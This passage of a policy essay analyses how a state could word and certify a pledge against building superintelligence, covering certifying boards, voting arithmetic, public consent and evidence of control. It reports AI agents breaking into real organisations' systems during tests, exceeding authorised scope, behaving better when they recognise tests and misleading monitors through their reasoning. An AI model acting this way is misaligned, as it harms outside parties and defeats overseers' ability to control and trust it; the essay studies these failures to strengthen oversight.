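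The third pledge works the same way at home, but it can cause a problem abroad if a rival has copied its wording. If the first state passes the test and builds a controllable system, it has "built a prohibited system", and the rival may then abandon its own promise without having learned to control superintelligence. This could start a race between the two states even though the first had followed the rules.

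Both faults in the third pledge have the same remedy, which is to let a rival's conduct loosen the technical limits but never the requirement of control. Its second sentence would become:

> If another state builds a prohibited system that has not passed an equivalent test of control, [State] may raise the limits in the annex after publishing its evidence and giving four months' public notice. [State] will still not build a prohibited system without the approvals above.

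The state could then train stronger models for defence while staying below superintelligence. Even this may be too restrictive for a government that thinks its rival can control a superintelligence, whether or not a test has shown it, because the government would have to let the rival pull ahead. That government should not sign the amended version, since it would probably abandon the promise at the first report of a foreign breakthrough.

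## Deciding who judges that control has been achieved

Two of the three sample pledges can end only after a certifier finds that control has been achieved, but the drafter still has to specify who the certifier is. A government that regrets its pledge may pressure the experts who make that finding, so it matters who appoints them, who pays them and what they are allowed to see.

No existing body is ready to judge whether control has been achieved. Most of those that can examine a frontier model need the developer's permission to do so, and none has clear authority to refuse approval. The UN's panel of scientists, the most representative candidate, does not examine models.

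### The candidates

| Candidate | Present mandate | Access to models | Funding | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own safety policy | Complete | Investors and customers | Can stop its own project, and can change its mind |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing within a government department | By agreement with companies | British taxpayers | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing and standards within the Commerce Department | Mainly by agreement with companies | American taxpayers | None of its own |
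| Private evaluators, such as METR | Whatever they agree with the developer | By the developer's permission | Donations, grants or fees | Can withhold their endorsement |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly summaries of existing research | None | UN support and voluntary donations | None |
| International network of institutes | Shared methods of testing | Through its members | Members' governments | None |
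| New agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Does not exist yet | Whatever states grant it | Probably dues from states | Whatever states grant it |
| Joint panel of rival states | Does not exist yet | Whatever the rivals grant it | The rivals | Potentially a veto for each |

A developer understands its system better than anyone else and stands to earn the most by approving it. Its engineers should supply the evidence, but if they also judged that evidence, the pledge would be no stronger than the promises companies made in Seoul. The licences Aguirre wants would also have to come from someone other than the applicant.

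Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills to judge whether control has been achieved, and its directors are willing to give ministers bad news, as they did in the November letter to Burnham that Faisal quotes. But the institute is a research organisation, not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop among the things British policy lacks.

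The institute's informal standing is also part of its value. According to Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A company that shares its models voluntarily may stop if the institute can veto its next product. If Parliament grants that veto, it should include a legal right of access to models in the same bill.

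The American centre is in a similar position, but its parent department has already shown that it can stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that officials imposed and lifted the order at their own discretion, without any statutory process. A certifier inside that department would be subject to the same discretion, and a minister could presumably get a finding of control just as quickly.

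Private evaluators have weaker ties to ministers but closer ties to the companies. Those ties can get them access, as when METR visited Anthropic in October, but the results of that visit were heavily redacted. Developers who can choose their evaluator will also tend to choose a lenient one. Banks did this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuer of a bond paid for its rating. A government can avoid this problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

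The international network of institutes would let several countries repeat one another's tests. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body in the table, counts the network among several forums that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The network could check a national institute's test results, but it has no procedure for telling a member that its leading company must wait to build superintelligence.

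The institution that Finland and Norway want UN members to explore could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors enter nuclear sites under legal agreements with each state. The agency's 35-member board can reach a finding over the objections of the country concerned. In September 2005 it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran resumed enriching uranium the following year. The agency has an easier task than the new institution would, because its inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the state's records. Inspectors for the new institution would have no similar way to measure whether people could stop a system that nobody had yet built.

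### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. It currently has two American and two Chinese members, and Yoshua Bengio is one of its two chairs. Its findings do not need UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

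In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking and that the institutions needed for independent assessments were still "embryonic". The panel can work quickly. In September, it published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, about two months after it happened. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Someone drafting a pledge could cite this definition, because it is close to the opposite of what the pledge would mean by control.

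The panel was uncertain whether a severe loss of control would occur, but it did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A certifier should reason the same way and count missing evidence against the applicant.

Even so, the panel could not certify anything under its current mandate. It summarises existing research, has no right to examine a company's models, and may not prescribe policy. The resolution also restricts it to civilian AI, so it could not assess a superintelligence that a military wanted to build. The General Assembly may reconsider the mandate during a review planned for 2027, so a pledge that names the panel would also need to name a successor.

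Critics also point to the panel's funding and possible conflicts of interest. In July, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the panel had not published individual declarations. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. None of this is evidence that anyone has bought influence over the panel, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a finding that control had been achieved would be hard to defend if an employee of the applicant had voted for it.

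After the September brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated the breach mainly as a fault in the model when it was also a failure of oversight by the company. Both can be true, but the criticism is a useful warning for a certifier because a company that leaves agents unsupervised for days can lose control of a model that a more careful company could have stopped.

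The panel's greatest handicap is that the United States opposed it. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The panel would be a natural source of advice for a country like Norway, but an American president would probably have to explain why he had handed the decision to a body his own government voted against.

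### What "broad scientific consensus" could mean

The October 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus but does not define it. The UN panel similarly says that its report represents "a broad consensus among its members". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel never specifies how much agreement it needs. This is a minor flaw in a summary of research, but the same omission in a pledge would let the government decide afterwards whether the condition had been met.

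The easiest way to measure consensus is a survey. The state would publish in advance a list of qualified scientists, the question and the majority required. These details can decide the result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably put the chance lower, so a rule that most scientists must put the risk below 10% would have been met in 2023, while a rule requiring two-thirds of them would not. Both rules would be far too lax, because a risk just under 10% would still be unacceptable.

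Such a survey measures general opinion. A survey used for certification would have to be about one proposed system, and the scientists would need to read the evidence before answering. Many would not bother or would lack clearance to see it. Developers employ a large share of the people who publish in the field, so a loose definition of "qualified" would give the applicant's own staff a vote, while a strict one could exclude most of the people who understand the system. If the rules required a minimum turnout, opponents could block certification by boycotting the survey.

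Climate scientists review the published research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and governments then approve the summary of their assessment line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval the panel's worst independence problem, because it lets governments filter the science. If a body certifying control of superintelligence used the same process, a government that wanted to hold back a rival could easily block the decision by objecting to the sentence stating that control had been achieved.

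The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each cycle. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow about a millionfold in six years, though the trend may well not last that long. Even between yearly reports, such as the UN panel's, they would grow tenfold. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that fields like AI need faster reporting than traditional panels have managed.

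The international scientific report on advanced AI safety, which Britain launched after the Bletchley summit, has a lighter procedure. Nominees from 30 countries advise its chair, who has the final say over who joins the writing group, so anyone who wanted to influence the result would start with the choice of chair. According to the UK government, the participants try to reach agreement, and the report can record any remaining dissent. That is good practice in a report, but a body certifying that control has been achieved eventually has to answer yes or no.

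The remaining option is a vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the UN panel's reports by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not, with notes of dissenting opinions. A vote produces an answer by a known date, and everyone can see how close it was. But it can be captured through appointments or little-noticed procedural rules. For example, the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the rules of the EU's AI panel to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. This suits routine business, but a pledge on superintelligence should not end because a few experts were away and missed the deadline to object.

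A government can also ignore its experts' vote. In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration asked 11 advisers whether the company's one favourable trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. None voted yes, but the agency approved the drug seven months later on different grounds. A pledge should therefore make the certifier's refusal binding on the government.

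The best arrangement is probably for the assessors to write an assessment and then hold a binding vote. The state could also survey outside specialists to check whether the assessors hold unusual views. If 80% of those specialists disagreed with the certifier, the legislature would want to know why before its own vote.

### A veto or a majority

Suppose that nine scientists sit on the certifying board. Each judges correctly four times out of five, whether or not people could really control the system, and the members' mistakes are independent of one another. If approval takes *k* votes, the chance that the board approves an uncontrollable system is the chance that at least *k* of the nine are wrong:

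chance of wrong approval = the sum, for *i* from *k* to 9, of C(9, *i*) × 0.2^*i* × 0.8^(9−*i*)

Here C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of nine. A similar sum gives the chance that the board refuses a system that people could in fact control.

| Votes needed to approve | Approves an uncontrollable system | Refuses a controllable system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
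| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 of 9, so that any member has a veto | 1 in 2 million | 87% |

A veto almost eliminates wrong approvals, but the board would then refuse nearly everything, making the pledge permanent in practice. Some supporters would be happy with that, but they should write an unconditional pledge instead, which would not require hearings.

The risk under a simple majority looks tolerable for a single application, but it grows if the company can reapply. If the company may try ten times with the same uncontrollable system, and the board judges it afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval rises to 18%. Requiring six votes lowers that chance to 3%. Limiting repeat applications therefore reduces the risk about as much as requiring an extra vote.

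The assumption of independent mistakes is the weakest part of the calculation. If all nine members rely on the same tests, which the developer designed and ran, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where they always err together, the chance of a wrong approval is 20% under every rule in the table, including a veto. Tucker and colleagues similarly criticize the UN panel for relying heavily on developers' evidence after warning about developers assessing themselves. Two teams that gather their own evidence would strengthen the pledge more than a dozen extra members reviewing the same evidence.

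Members may also vote for reasons unrelated to control. Suppose the pledging state nominates three of the nine, its rival nominates three, and those six choose the other three. A company in the pledging state applies. All three of that state's nominees approve, as do two of the jointly chosen members and one of the rival's nominees. With six of nine votes, the application passes under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. It fails if each member has a veto or if the rules require at least two votes from each state's nominees.

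Whether it should fail depends on why the rival's other two nominees refused. They may have found a flaw that the rest missed, or their government may have told them to refuse whatever the evidence because it wanted time to catch up. The board should require every member who refuses to publish reasons and describe a result that would change the verdict. A member acting on instructions will find it hard to do this convincingly, though a clever one can keep asking for more tests.

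The board should lean towards refusal when it cannot guard against both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. A wrong refusal delays the system's benefits, and people could die from diseases it might have cured. But the company can return with better evidence, whereas a wrong approval may be irreversible. Requiring six of nine votes for approval, including two from each side, is a reasonable compromise. The board should count absences and abstentions as refusals, and it should need fewer votes to suspend an approval than to grant one.

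### Public consent

Scientists can judge whether people will be able to stop a superintelligence, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should build it. A voter might accept that a system is perfectly controllable and still oppose it because it would put her out of work, or because she dislikes the company that would control it. Public enthusiasm, in turn, cannot make an uncontrollable system safe. The pledge should require approval on both questions, from different bodies, and approval from one should not make up for rejection by the other.

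The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its statement in October 2025. In the survey, 64% said either that no one should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that no one should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast development with little regulation. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points.

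That combination makes the figure much less useful for ending a pledge than for starting one. If a certifier approved a system, some of the 64% would consider their condition met and others would still be opposed, but the total does not show how many are in each group. A campaign group commissioned the poll, which covered only one country. Respondents answered about nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have hardened since. A government that wanted to use polls should ask separately about "not yet" and "never", and repeat the questions every year.

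Polls are a poor way to give consent, since respondents have usually thought about the question for less than a minute and nobody can hold them responsible for their answers. A legislative vote is better because legislators can question the certifier, read secret evidence and be voted out. But they are easier to lobby than the public, and in a parliamentary system the government usually controls the majority. A pledge can guard against this by requiring a two-thirds vote, or two votes with an election in between.

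A referendum gives a decision more legitimacy, but it can come too late. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A country might not be able to leave a superintelligence idle as Austria did the power station, so any referendum has to come before training begins. The Austrian vote also raises the question of what "strong" buy-in means, since few people would have called it strong if the station had won by the same margin.

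A citizens' assembly is a group of a few dozen to a few hundred people, chosen by lot to resemble the population and given time to hear evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Assemblies are slow and small, and whoever picks the expert witnesses has a lot of influence. They work well before a binding vote. For most states, an assembly whose report the legislature must debate before voting would be more practical than a referendum.

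None of these methods gives people abroad a say, though they would share the risk. The pledging state could at least publish the certifier's assessment and invite other governments to respond before its legislature votes. This would be more than anyone offers people abroad now, though it would not amount to their consent.

### When the rival rejects the certifier

Suppose the United States makes the pledge and an American institute later certifies that an American company can control a superintelligence. The United States would have kept its promise legally, but China might see a government excusing its own company and would have strong reason to start building too. The United States would view a Chinese certification the same way. A national pledge is valid without a rival's approval, but if the rival does not believe the certifier, ending the pledge may start the race it was supposed to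 prevent.

A neutral third party would be the obvious judge if the United States and China both accepted one. China voted for the UN panel, and *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the panel's September warning without objection. That warning was easy for China to accept because it concerned an American company. The United States voted against the panel. Stanciuc noted that neither country signed the call led by Norway and Finland.

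The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that the United States and China will not trust each other and will have little trust in anyone else. It seats both countries on the executive council and gives special weight to each country's own efforts to check the other. Each government would rely on inspectors and intelligence officers it already trusts. The treaty also keeps the council small so that it can respond faster.

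In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a similar arrangement for their nuclear programmes, a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. It has lasted more than 30 years. But the two countries had already become friendlier before it was created, and neither had a bomb. Under such an arrangement, American and Chinese officials would open their most valuable commercial and military secrets to a competitor.

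They could limit the exposure by keeping the model themselves and letting the rival choose some of the tests. The rival's experts would bring their tests to a secure building, watch the developer run them, and take home only the results. This would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but the rival would still learn something from watching a frontier model work. If a government cannot accept even this, its certificate would probably persuade only its allies.

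Joint certification also works best when the two rivals are about equally advanced. If each has a company close to superintelligence, each needs the other's approval, and a government that refuses unreasonably can expect the other to do the same. If one is two years behind, it loses nothing by refusing and gains time to catch up. No voting rule can remove this incentive, so the leading state can only decide whether its rival's refusal should block approval or delay it for a fixed period of further testing. A state that believes an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone should accept the block, but one that mainly fears falling behind will insist on the delay, and its rival will then trust its pledge less.

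A clause for a state that accepts the block might read:

> The certifier is a board of nine scientists. [State] appoints three and invites [rival] to appoint three, and these six choose the other three. If [rival] appoints nobody within 90 days, the national science academies of three states without a leading AI developer fill its seats. The board may examine any system, record or site in [State] that bears on an application, and may commission its own tests. Approval requires six votes, including two from each group of three. Any four members may suspend an approval. Nobody who has worked for or held shares in an applicant within the past five years may serve. An applicant may apply once a year. [State] will not build, or allow anyone to build, a system that the board has refused.

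The empty-seat rule stops a rival from blocking every application by boycotting the board. The rival might still not believe the result, but its complaints would be less convincing to others if it had boycotted the board. A levy on developers, paid several years in advance, would fund the board's salaries so that a finance minister unhappy with the board could not cut them. The clause is too elaborate for Norway, which has no rival in the race. Norway could appoint scientists from several countries to all nine seats and drop the rule about groups.

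## Deciding what evidence would show control

A certifying board could have full access to a company's records and still not know what evidence would show that a new model can be reliably controlled. The board would have to judge a model that nobody has built using evidence from less capable models that already exist. Engineers face a similar problem when they test a scale model of a bridge, but they know how the strength of steel changes with size. Nobody has an equivalent rule for AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that risk is hard to bound even a few months ahead.

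### Counting clean trials

The most familiar evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model a task, often with an opportunity to do something it shouldn't, and record what it does. For today's models, these tests give a fair idea of how often they misbehave in the situations the testers thought of.

Suppose a company orders its model to stop in 3,000 separate trials, and it stops every time. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3000. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

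(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

That sounds reassuring until the system goes to work. If it acts a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Lower rates need far more trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
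| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in ten years |

The trials in the last row would take about 350 years at one per second. A company could run many at once, but it would need software to grade them, and no grader is accurate enough to notice one failure in 3.7 billion. Many failures would be trivial, but if a superintelligence ignored an order to stop, people may not get another chance to stop it.

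The company also has to register its trials in advance. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a company that ran 20 batches of that size and submitted only the best would have a 64% chance of submitting one with no failures.

The result also depends heavily on which situations the testers count. After several of its models entered real outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four such incidents, involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Yet when the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, one of those models, the model acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs. The two figures are compatible because in most of the 481 million records the model had no reason to break into anything. A certifier should ask how often the system fails when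 it has both a motive and an opportunity, since the average over ordinary office work is a very poor measure of that.

### When the system can recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the system behaves in a trial as it would in real use. If it can tell that it is being tested, its judgement about the situation affects the result. Running the test 3,000 times does not remove the resulting error, because every trial repeats it.

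Imagine a system that always obeys when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails at a rate *f*. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the testers will see this failure rate:

failure rate in tests = *f* × (1 − *r*)

The 3,000 trials without a failure still show that the failure rate in testing is below 0.1%. But if the system behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, its real failure rate could be higher. It could be as high as 1% if the system recognises 90% of tests, and 10% if it recognises 99%. At 99.9%, the trials don't rule out any failure rate. A more capable system will probably recognise more tests, so the same record is weaker evidence of control when it comes from a stronger model.

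Test results can mislead even if the system isn't plotting anything. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. METR (2026) warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic report that models' awareness of being tested may have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

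More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. The most convincing test of whether people can stop a superintelligence that runs an electricity grid would be to let it run one, but if the test failed, they would be unable to stop a superintelligence in control of a real grid.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In each incident, a Claude model taking part in a hacking exercise had entered a real organisation's systems. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened in January.

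The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access in the tests that led to its incident. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

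Anthropic's models lacked the safeguards that protect its released products, and the company found no sign in its four cases that they had hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It would therefore be a mistake to read these incidents as attempts by AI to escape human control for good. They are more worrying as evidence of how far testing can be trusted. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

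Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it no longer trusted that explanation. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the worst incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

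Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test. If two expert teams can't settle this for models they can run as often as they like, a certifier should be very cautious about a similar improvement in a system that nobody has built.

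### Reading a model's reasoning and its internals

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it. This often reveals a bad plan before the model carries it out, and it can also show why a model did something. Anthropic's researchers trusted the written reasoning and the models' answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because they had the most experience interpreting these two kinds of evidence.

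A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader, and it does not include everything that influences the model. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Questioning a model has similar limits. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

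Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Anthropic as having exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". A certifier should therefore ask for the training records as well as the reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning may also stop working for a superintelligence, which might do most of its thinking without writing it down, or write arguments that no person could follow.

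Researchers can also study the numbers a model's network computes as it works. One of Anthropic's tools translates these numbers into a paragraph in ordinary language, and another measures how closely they match the patterns that usually come before a particular word. This evidence does not depend on the model's honesty, but the first tool's output sometimes contains made-up content, and the second gives only scores for single words. In the Mythos 5 case, the tools' results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

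When both tools detect the same concept, Anthropic treats this as meaningful evidence that the concept was present. Showing that a concept is absent is much harder, but a certifier would need to do this to know that a superintelligence had no intention of resisting its operators. The tools also describe a network in human words, and a superintelligence may use ideas that we have no words for.

### Safety cases and METR's review

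A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, but they are new for AI. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

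The August 2026 report is a much larger version of the same exercise. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that other safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it did. Listing the claims separately lets critics challenge them one at a time, and can show how quickly doubts add up. If a case depends on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. Anthropic's case is less fragile than that because its claims partly support one another.

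Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. METR reviewed the argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

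Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples missing from the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review has limits too, which they disclose. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

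For a pledge, the reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. An argument that a model is too weak to do much harm stops applying when the company trains a stronger one, and it could never apply to a superintelligence. That argument is becoming harder to make even for current models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A certifier who learns four months late that a model has crossed a threshold can't use that threshold to stop anything.

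### Whether anyone could prove it mathematically

The licences that Aguirre wants would require companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable. If a guarantee means a mathematical proof that works for every possible system, nobody can give one. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues showed why in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), using Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

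The newer argument starts with a hypothetical perfect checker, which could tell for any program whether running it would harm people. To find out whether a harmless program ever finishes, someone could write a second program that runs the first and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if the first finishes, so the checker's verdict on the second would show whether the first finishes. The checker could then do what Turing proved impossible, so it cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence would require such a checker, because a superintelligence could in principle run any program.

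The usual reply is that a certifier has to judge only one system, whose designers can choose to build something they know how to analyse, and that it may refuse whenever it is unsure. A certifier that approves only what it can prove, and rejects everything else, doesn't contradict either theorem. Turing's result still allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a program which adds two numbers will finish. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires.

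The reply is correct, but a proof about a superintelligence would be much harder. A frontier model consists of an enormous number of learned values that no person chose one by one, so there is no design to compare with a specification. Nobody has written the specification either, which would need a mathematical definition of "people can stop this system" that covers people who are tired or afraid, or whom the system has talked out of stopping it. AI may make the proving much easier, but a proof of the wrong statement would not show that people can stop the system, however carefully a computer checked it.

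Proofs will probably be most useful for small, separate components, such as the software that carries out a shutdown order. A drafter should avoid "guarantee" and "prove" in the condition for lifting the ban, because either word would make the ban permanent if read strictly and would add nothing if read loosely.

### What a stepwise standard would require

No single piece of evidence can justify going straight from today's models to a superintelligence, so a certifier could require a company to get there in steps. OpenAI's proposed limits would work in a similar way. How much each step shows depends mostly on what the company predicted beforehand. Anyone can explain a test result afterwards, but a company that correctly forecasts what its next five systems will be able to do, and how often they will fail to obey, has shown that it understands something about how they change.

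The certifier also needs to know how good its own evaluators are. A separate team can test them by training models with hidden faults and seeing whether the evaluators find them. By the same arithmetic as before, evaluators who find all 20 faults in 20 models could still be missing up to 14% of such faults. Faults that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Judging each model just before its release would leave gaps, because companies use their models internally first. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising. Such an assessment could cover unreleased models and how the company monitors them, and would not have to fit into the last weeks before a release.

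A clause that sets this standard might read:

> The certifier will consider an application to build a prohibited system only after the applicant has completed five steps, each with a permitted system more capable than the last. Before each step, the applicant must file a forecast of the system's abilities and of how often it will fail to obey people who direct, correct or stop it. Evaluators whom the applicant neither chooses nor pays then measure both. If the system is more capable, or fails to obey more often, than forecast, the step does not count, and the applicant may not train a more capable system until the certifier accepts an explanation. The evaluators must also find faults that a separate team has hidden in test models. The applicant must support its case with at least two kinds of evidence that would not fail for the same reason. The claim that a system is too weak to cause harm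 is not evidence of control.

The certifier would have to set the size of a step. If each step were a doubling of METR's time horizon, five steps would take about 18 months at the current rate, plus the time for testing. But METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the most capable systems, so someone would first have to write harder ones. Each step should also be small enough for people to recover if the new system turns out to be uncontrollable, and the certifier would have to estimate how small that is.

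The last step is the hardest to justify. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), writing for colleagues at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. One reason to worry is that people can usually check the work of a system that is no better than they are, but will increasingly have to rely on other AI systems to check the work of a better one. Five successful steps below human level are therefore only weak evidence about the first step above it. Anthropic's report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. No certifier will be able to remove this remaining risk, so a state that cannot accept it should choose the unconditional pledge.

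## Making the pledge bind companies that seek superintelligence

A certifier can refuse only companies that must apply for approval, and a pledge does not by itself require any company to apply. Several companies have said they aim to build superintelligence. If a pledge is carelessly worded, a government could comply with it while a company in its own country did what other governments thought the pledge had ruled out.

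### What the companies want to build

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He has since become more guarded, but in a statement on 30 November 2026 OpenAI still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to its launch page. He originally planned to release nothing before reaching that goal, but by November 2025 he was more open to releasing systems gradually. An unconditional pledge not to build superintelligence would outlaw the company's whole purpose.

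In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The last stage of his roadmap is AI that improves itself. The third clause of the model definition would forbid that stage unless people kept making the main research decisions.

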